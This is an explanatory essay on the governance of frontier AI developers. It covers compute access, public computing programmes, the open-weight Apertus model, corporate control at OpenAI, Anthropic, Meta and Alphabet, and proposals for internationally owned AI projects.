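Competition limited the damage from OpenAI's decision to end Cursor's access to its models. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" and that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Cursor's users could still reach the models through their own OpenAI accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, and Anthropic promised more computing power for its models in Cursor.

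American competition law would probably not have helped Cursor. Companies are generally free to choose their customers, and the Supreme Court has kept the exceptions narrow. A company that might lose 5% of its traffic would struggle to prove that competition as a whole had suffered. But OpenAI isn't the only developer to have done this. In 2025 Anthropic cut most of its direct supply to Windsurf, another coding tool, amid reports that OpenAI would buy it. If every leading developer refused to supply tools owned by its rivals, a new tool would need its own frontier model to be safe from a cutoff.

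### How public programmes share out computing power

Public computing programmes try to give researchers and small companies another source of chips. They differ a good deal in who owns the machines and who can use them.

The US National Science Foundation has run a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) since January 2024. Researchers and teachers at American institutions submit proposals, and successful applicants receive time on public supercomputers or credits for commercial services. Companies donated some of this capacity. Microsoft, for example, pledged $20 million in cloud credits, and Nvidia pledged $30 million in technology and support. The pilot therefore widens access to AI infrastructure, but companies still own some of that infrastructure.

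Europe's AI factories are support centres built around public supercomputers. The EU and participating countries pay for most of them through a joint body called EuroHPC, which had chosen 19 sites by October 2025. Startups and small companies can apply for free computing time. The smallest awards provide up to 5,000 chip-hours and the middle ones up to 50,000. Larger requests get a fuller expert review. At the rate used earlier, training a model at the EU's systemic-risk threshold takes about 7 million H100-hours, equal to 140 middle awards of the maximum size. A startup could use a middle award to adapt an existing model but not to build a frontier model.

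The planned gigafactories are meant for training frontier AI models. In April 2025 the Commission proposed up to five, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Private consortia would supply much of the money and run the sites, so the gigafactories would be only partly public.

California's SB 53, which also regulates frontier developers, provides for a public cloud called CalCompute. A group that includes academics, labour representatives and public-interest advocates is to design the cloud and report by 1 January 2027, which gives outside groups an unusual role in writing the access rules. This work goes ahead only if the legislature funds it, and the law neither buys chips nor commits the state to building the cloud.

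India mostly subsidises private capacity. Under its IndiaAI Mission, data-centre companies offer chips at agreed prices, and the government pays up to 40% of the cost for approved startups, researchers and public bodies. By late 2025 the companies had offered about 38,000 chips, at an average price to users of roughly 65 rupees (less than $1) an hour. India could expand quickly because it didn't have to build its own data centres, but the companies still own the chips.

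### Apertus, a publicly built model

Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer with over 10,000 Nvidia chips. The larger version learned from 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

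a little under two-thirds of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It used around 6 million chip-hours, which would cost $18 million at a commercial price of $3 an hour. Salaries and earlier experiments would add to that.

Most open-weight developers publish a finished model and little about how they made it. The Swiss team also published its training code, its methods for assembling the data, and copies of the model from different stages of training, so other researchers can study how the model learned and check many of the team's claims. The data covered more than 1,000 languages. The team excluded pages from websites whose owners had opted out of AI use, even when the pages were in older collections.

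The team reported that the larger Apertus model, before it was tuned to follow instructions, averaged 67.5% on six tests of general language understanding. Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size, released 14 months earlier, scored 67.3%, and Alibaba's slightly larger Qwen2.5 scored 69.8%. These tests don't separate models well, since the small version of Apertus scored 65.8%. They also leave out the long mathematics, programming and agent tasks on which developers now compare their best systems. Apertus was released without special training for extended reasoning, and it is far behind the leading models of 2026 on such tasks.

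Apertus is good evidence that public institutions can build a useful model and explain how they did it. It might suit a government office that needs to handle Romansh, one of Switzerland's national languages, or wants to know what data a model was trained on. But it doesn't give the Swiss public a substitute for the strongest commercial systems, and commercial developers have little reason to fear losing their most demanding customers to it.

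### Public budgets beside company spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. The table converts each public programme to a yearly average, at $1.12 to the euro.

| Programme | Total | Period | Average per year | Share of $725 billion |
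|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full NAIRR, as a federal task force proposed in 2023 | $2.6 billion | Six years | $0.43 billion | 0.06% |
| EU AI factories and their supercomputers | €10 billion | 2021–2027 | $1.6 billion | 0.22% |
| EU gigafactories, including private money | €20 billion | Five years (assumed) | $4.5 billion | 0.62% |
| IndiaAI Mission | About $1.25 billion | Five years | $0.25 billion | 0.03% |

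Together these come to about $6.8 billion a year, or 0.9% of the four companies' planned spending. The comparison is rough, because some of the companies' money goes on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, while the public totals include staff and training. The NAIRR figure is a proposal, and the pilot has cost far less. Even if only half of the companies' spending went on AI, the public total would still be under 2% of that amount.

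Chip counts give a similar picture. Germany's JUPITER, one of Europe's largest public supercomputers, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025. If the EU built all five gigafactories with chips worth 2.5 H100s each, they would have

5 × 100,000 × 2.5 = 1.25 million H100-equivalents,

slightly more than Oracle had at the end of 2025. That would be a large public investment, but the hyperscalers will own far more by the time anyone can switch the gigafactories on.

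### Whether public computing gives the public leverage

Supporters of public computing argue that a government with its own machines depends less on companies and can negotiate better terms with them. It can also fund work that companies neglect and give independent researchers the computing power to check companies' claims. Sceptics reply that public programmes are too small to put competitive pressure on the largest cloud companies, and that they buy from the same suppliers. The public supercomputers Alps and JUPITER both run on Nvidia chips made by TSMC, so a government that builds such a machine depends somewhat less on cloud companies but more on chip companies.

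Buying chips still gives a government more freedom than renting them. A cloud company can suspend an account or change its terms, but Nvidia can't easily stop a university from using machines already installed there. The Swiss team decided for itself what to train and what to publish. A government depends on its supplier again when it needs repairs or wants a newer machine, and American export controls could delay that purchase.

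How much computing a government needs depends on what the capacity is for. To bargain with a hyperscaler over price, it would need a credible alternative for a large part of its work, which none of these programmes offers. Safety research often needs much less. A team with 50,000 chip-hours could run 64 chips for about a month, enough for many experiments on open-weight models. But computing power doesn't give researchers access to closed models. To examine Astra's weights, they would need OpenAI's permission or a law requiring access.

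A public owner can also abuse its position. The National Science Foundation cancelled more than 1,000 research grants in 2025, many of them for work on diversity or misinformation that the Trump administration disliked. Officials could use the same discretion over computing time. A public programme is a broad institution only if its users and the wider public can contest such decisions, but most of these programmes leave allocation to officials and expert reviewers.

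### What open weights add

Open weights limit a developer's power to cut customers off. OpenAI can end Cursor's access to a closed model, but a business that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them whatever the developer decides. Many cloud companies can offer the same open model and compete on price. Researchers can also study its internals, which makes modest amounts of public computing much more useful.

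Running a large model still takes hardware. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Apertus's larger version take up about 140 gigabytes of memory, so it needs at least two H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least 13, even at one byte per parameter. Serving many users takes far more. Most people who use an open model will therefore rent the chips, often from the same hyperscalers.

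Private companies also decide whether to release the next version of an open model. Meta or DeepSeek could publish one model and keep its successor closed, leaving users with one that slowly falls behind. Some licences restrict who may use the weights, as Meta's did for Europeans. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models will belong to the leading seller of the chips that run them.

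Openness also makes some public rules harder to enforce. A regulator can order a company to withdraw a closed model, but it can't retrieve copies of an open model that thousands of people have downloaded, and users can often remove the safeguards. Open weights reduce the power of a few owners partly by making it harder for anyone, including a parliament, to control a model after its release. The benefit may outweigh the loss of control for a model like Apertus, but may not for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

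### The four questions

Legislatures write competition law, and authorities apply it to particular companies and deals. Officials write most of the access rules for public computers. OpenAI and other private owners decide which customers to supply unless competition law stops them.

Competition authorities can demand internal documents, and rivals often report problems to them. The agencies that fund public computing check how researchers use the computing time they receive.

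Under competition law, authorities and courts can block a merger, order changes and impose fines, but only to protect competition. A public agency that owns a computer can refuse or withdraw access to it, but this gives the agency no power over a company that uses its own chips.

Legislatures can rewrite competition law and expand or close a public computing programme, and voters can replace the legislators. But customers of a cloud company and users of a public supercomputer do not normally elect the people who set the terms of service.

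## Who controls the companies that build the strongest models

Most leading AI developers currently answer to a few founders or a small board. Competition law and public computing put outside pressure on these companies. Changing the charters and voting rules that determine who can dismiss a chief executive could also broaden control. Some researchers have proposed opening ownership of these companies to the world or merging their work into an international project.

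A company's directors normally hire and dismiss the chief executive, so whoever elects the directors has ultimate control. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect them, with one vote per share. Of the five companies below, only Microsoft still works this way.

| Company | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who can change the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board, which the OpenAI Foundation appoints | Mainly the foundation's board, after notifying two state attorneys general |
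| Anthropic | The board, most of which a trust appoints | The founders and employees together, on one reading of its rules |
| Meta | The board, which Mark Zuckerberg can replace | Zuckerberg |
| Google's parent, Alphabet | The board, which Larry Page and Sergey Brin can replace if they agree | Page and Brin |
| Microsoft | The board, which shareholders elect every year | A majority of shareholders, usually on the board's proposal |

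Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, so in practice only he can dismiss himself. He holds about 60% of the votes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*, because his shares carry ten votes each and most others carry one. If a founder owns a fraction *s* of a company in ten-vote shares and everyone else has one-vote shares, the founder's share of the votes is

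10*s* / (10*s* + 1 − *s*) = 10*s* / (1 + 9*s*).

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder can hold a majority of the votes with just over 9% of the shares, and 60% of the votes with about 13%. Alphabet has also issued shares with no votes, so Page and Brin could hold just over half the votes at the end of 2024 with about 6% of the shares.

Shareholders who can't win a vote can still raise a problem, but managers are free to ignore them. Meta spent years resisting shareholders who raised children's safety at annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Ordinary shareholders might instead demand faster releases, and OpenAI and Anthropic both set up unusual boards to resist that pressure.

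### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to make advanced AI benefit humanity. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could raise money from investors and pay them limited profits. The nonprofit's board kept control of the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission, not to the investors.

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, the chief executive and a fellow director. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no example. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had almost no warning. Within three days it had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. By then, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave unless the board resigned. On 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed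 him left the board.

Nobody had disputed the board's legal right to act. The board lost because it would have had little left to govern if the staff had gone, and Microsoft could offer them both salaries and chips. The staff had money at stake too, since investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 is the only time a mission-bound board has tried to remove the head of a leading AI developer, but it is limited evidence of what such boards can do. Directors who had explained their reasons and prepared the staff might have kept enough support. A law firm's review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety, so the episode can't show whether a board could stop a dangerous project. Still, two of the directors who left afterward, Helen Toner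 and Tasha McCauley, argued in *The Economist* in 2024 that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

The public learned much more about the board's reasons in 2025 through a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, a competitor. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, testified that he had written a 52-page memo for his colleagues accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another.

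### The conditions on OpenAI

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan for its nonprofit to give up control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan five months later, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states and could have sued to block the plan.

They let a revised version go ahead in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, took about 26% of it and Microsoft about 27%. OpenAI accepted several conditions:

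- Only the foundation appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the foundation's board can require safeguards and stop the release of a model.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company, and within a year the foundation had to have at least two directors who weren't.
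- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

The second condition is stricter than ordinary company law, and the third gives a named group of people the power to stop a release. But when the conversion took effect, all of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, except for the committee's chair. If the company's directors had released a model recklessly, the decision whether to remove them would have fallen mostly to those same directors.

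Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and donated to it, argued in his lawsuit that the company had betrayed its charitable purpose. A federal judge refused in March 2025 to block the conversion while the case continued, and the suit has not undone it. Most people could not have brought such a case, because American law leaves supervising charities largely to attorneys general.

The conditions may also change. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to list its shares at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

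### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to counter investor pressure. The trust is meant to have five trustees, with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security. They have no financial stake in the company and choose their successors in consultation with it. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors.

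The trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to persuade its four directors to dismiss him, or replace them with people who would.

Until 2026, the main doubt about the trust concerned investors' power over it. The trust's designers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that, as a failsafe, a large enough majority of shareholders could override the trustees, and that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the question of whether this left the trust subordinate to the people it was supposed to restrain.

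Anthropic made its founders a third centre of power before it listed its shares in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires before a share sale, describes five classes of share.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and others including the founders | One per share |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters |
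| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters, including the election of directors the trust doesn't choose |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |

The founders decide by majority how to cast the 50.1%, so four people can settle any general vote (Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they can't agree, their votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders (Libnanews' *Anthropic*). If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, Anthropic waits another 450 days and then ends the arrangement by taking back the Class F share without payment. After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it hard for a new majority of shareholders to replace the board quickly (The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*).

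Anthropic argues that its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Seven people are also harder to corrupt or mislead than one. By contrast, SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June with power concentrated in Elon Musk. But Anthropic's founders started the company together and most still help run it, so they are less independent of one another than seven unrelated people would be.

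Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the rules that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, Anthropic's staff have a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used informally in 2023. If the trust dismissed Amodei against the wishes of his co-founders and staff, it would probably lose, much as OpenAI's board did. The trust would have more influence if the founders were divided.

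### What a stock market listing changes

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of AI systems for as long as safety required, and not to "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz had found Anthropic's registration document less bold, because he read it to mean the company would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

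The founders' votes protect Anthropic from shareholders who want it to hurry, but they don't protect it from its bills. The Tech Portal reports that the company has promised to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and other infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion. At that rate a year's revenue would be

4 × $16.96 billion ≈ $67.8 billion,

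slightly less than the payments due, before salaries and everything else. Anthropic also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the listing, so it could afford a pause of several months. A much longer one would be hard to reconcile with its contracts, whatever the founders wanted.

Listing gives outsiders more information. Anthropic had to publish its accounts and voting rules, and investors can sue over false statements in them. Shareholders in a listed Delaware public benefit corporation can also sue if the directors fail to weigh its public purpose. They must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price of $83, the threshold was about 24,100 shares. Someone who is harmed by a model but owns no shares can't bring this kind of case.

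Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its listing amid concerns about AI safety (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). By November the company was preparing to list in 2027 (Ryan, *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*). Its foundation would still appoint the directors after listing unless the attorneys general agreed to a different arrangement.

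### Open Global Investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests building on share ownership. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Under his model, one or more listed companies would develop it, and anyone in the world could invest. He thinks the present situation already resembles the model and wants to move closer to it. The fullest version, with a single American company, would work like this:

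1. The company sells its shares widely, including to foreign governments and citizens of rival states. No country's investors can own more than some high limit, perhaps 20%.
2. It may issue several classes of share, for example with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes. Anyone can buy the first class, but only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI can buy classes with more votes.
3. The charter requires stronger oversight than usual, with a board that meets more often and has resources to examine the company's work. Charities ideally own a significant part of the shares.
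4. The American government sets safety rules and can stop a release or a whole line of development. In return it promises not to nationalise the company or tax it punitively.

The company would raise money from customers and from investors seeking profits. A leading company would get cheap capital and some protection from seizure. Foreign governments would have something to lose if the project failed, which might make them a little less eager to race against it. Bostrom also sees an advantage in using property law that courts already know how to apply, because a new international body would have to invent its rules under great pressure.

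The obvious objection is that votes would follow wealth. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but he asks what the realistic alternative is. He answers with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when a few people have everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. If the United States nationalised the project and every American had an equal stake, 4.2% of the world's people would share everything and the rest would have nothing, giving a coefficient of

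1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96.

By this measure, open investment is less unequal than American nationalisation. Governments, religious organisations and charities could also buy shares for people who can't afford them.

The calculation describes influence only if votes are proportional to shares, and they easily might not be. In Bostrom's example of a company with 1,000 shares, one share with 1,000 votes would outvote the other 999. He offers these numbers only as an illustration and wants both votes and profits to be widely spread. Fund managers already cast many small investors' votes. Bostrom cites an estimate that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street control about 25% of the votes in the large American companies in the S&P 500, and compares this to citizens delegating power to elected politicians. Unlike citizens, though, savers can't vote out the people who represent them and can only move to another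 fund.

Anthropic's listing let the public invest in the company without sharing control of it. According to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026), the company set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer for ordinary investors. The offer covered about 7% of the company, so ordinary investors could buy around 1.5% of it. Even if every Class A shareholder outside the founding group voted together, the Class F share would outvote them.

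### An allied project and an international agency

Some governments might not be satisfied with shares in an American company. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that they regulate frontier AI together and eventually build it together. His plan has four parts, each of which could begin before the next was ready:

1. Each country regulates large training runs, first by requiring notice and risk assessments, and later perhaps by approving runs in advance.
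2. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), harmonises these rules, checks that countries apply them and helps share the benefits of AI.
3. Under a treaty on advanced chips, only countries that meet the agency's standards can import them.
4. The United States, its allies and leading companies carry out frontier training runs together in a public-private partnership, with strict security.

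Companies and countries would join at each stage to get access to chips. A company that refused oversight couldn't get enough chips for a frontier training run, and neither could a country outside the treaty. Belfield thinks this could work because so few companies make the necessary equipment. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while the controlled nuclear goods he compares them with have between 6 and 59 each.

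An agency modeled on the IAEA would give every member one vote in a general conference but leave most decisions to a smaller board. Members would pay according to their wealth. The partnership would need far more money than the agency. Belfield expects frontier projects to require hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, which governments and companies would have to share. They would start with a pilot project and add other projects if it succeeded. Agreements with rival states would come last.

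A single project could concentrate power even further, the same objection raised earlier against a merger of the American developers. Belfield replies that if costs keep rising, only the richest companies and states will be able to train frontier models, so the alternatives to a single project are huge projects run by large technology companies or by single nations. A partnership of several governments could be more legitimate than either and less prone to misuse.

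This reply assumes that better models will keep needing much more computing power. He states this assumption openly and accepts that cheaper methods would make the case much weaker. Several governments can restrain one another only if each has real authority, but the United States would bring most of the chips and leading companies. Bostrom's single-company version has the same weakness, since the government could hold back competitors and waive competition law. He takes no position on whether one company would be better than several.

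### CERN and Intelsat as models

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and Intelsat, which built the first global satellite network, are the usual examples of countries jointly owning advanced technology. In 2024, Juijn and colleagues proposed a CERN for AI, and in 2025, MacAskill and Hadshar proposed an Intelsat for AI.

| | CERN | Intelsat before it became a private company in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
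| Members | 25 states today | Over 80 states by 1973, later more than 140 |
| Votes | One per state | On the governing board, by investment share, with no member above 40% |
| Money | Contributions based on national income | Investment in proportion to each member's use of the network |
| Why states joined | None could afford such large machines alone | They wanted access to international calls and broadcasts |

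CERN is the more inclusive model because each member state has an equal vote. But its budget is roughly $1.5 billion a year, about 0.2% of what four American companies planned to invest in 2026. To match that investment, the members of a CERN for AI would have to pay hundreds of times as much. CERN also publishes its results and does no military work, and governments are unlikely to accept either rule for the strongest AI models.

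Intelsat is closer to what powerful states might agree to. The United States had the technology and began with about 61% of the votes, then accepted a limit of 40% in a later agreement. A major decision normally needed two-thirds of the votes and at least four board members, so the United States could block a decision but couldn't pass one alone. It had a reason to compromise because an international call needs a ground station at each end. A frontier developer doesn't need foreign partners in the same way, although the Netherlands and Taiwan could use their hold over chipmaking to bargain.

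Bostrom doubts that any international project could start soon enough. Negotiating a treaty might take years, the leading states and companies would have to give up their advantages, and a staff drawn from nearly 200 countries would be hard to protect from spies. A project limited to allied countries would avoid some of these problems because it would exclude most of the world.

### Who holds the machines

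A data centre stands in some country, and that country's police and soldiers can enter it regardless of any charter or treaty. No government has much reason to seize a particle collider, but an AI system that could give one state a military or economic lead would be far more tempting.

To guard against the host government seizing the company, Bostrom proposes spreading a significant part of its data centres across several countries, so that no government could seize them all. If the host broke its promises, other governments could take the machines on their own territory. He also mentions a lock that would let a set number of parties act together to disable important hardware. Laws, treaties and repeated public pledges would add some protection. But he relies mostly on incentives, since influential people in the host country would own shares and lose money if their government seized the company.

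These replies are weaker in 2026 than they may have seemed a year earlier. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and President Trump opposes letting American companies build data centres abroad. A government can also hurt a company without seizing it. The Department of Defense excluded Anthropic from its supply chain even though Amazon and Google, two of the most influential American companies, owned large stakes in Anthropic. Wealthy shareholders may deter confiscation, but they evidently don't prevent every kind of pressure.

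### The four questions

Founders, directors and their lawyers write the companies' charters within limits set by state law. Two attorneys general added conditions for OpenAI. Governments would write the rules of an international project, but under Open Global Investment they would share that role with the company.

Directors oversee the managers, and at Anthropic trustees choose most of the directors. Financial regulators and investors examine what a listed company discloses. The attorneys general can monitor whether OpenAI meets its conditions, and the agency Belfield proposes would check whether countries enforce their own rules.

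A board can dismiss a chief executive, but OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests that it needs the support of the staff and of whoever supplies the chips to make the dismissal last. OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release, and the state attorneys general could go to court. Small shareholders can rarely force a company to do anything. A host government could override all of these groups.

Zuckerberg can change Meta's arrangement alone, and Page and Brin can change Alphabet's together. Anthropic's founders appear to need the employees' support to overrule the trust. The public has a say mainly through state politics. Californians and Delawareans elect their states' attorneys general, and Delaware's roughly one million residents elect the legislature that writes the company law for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alphabet.
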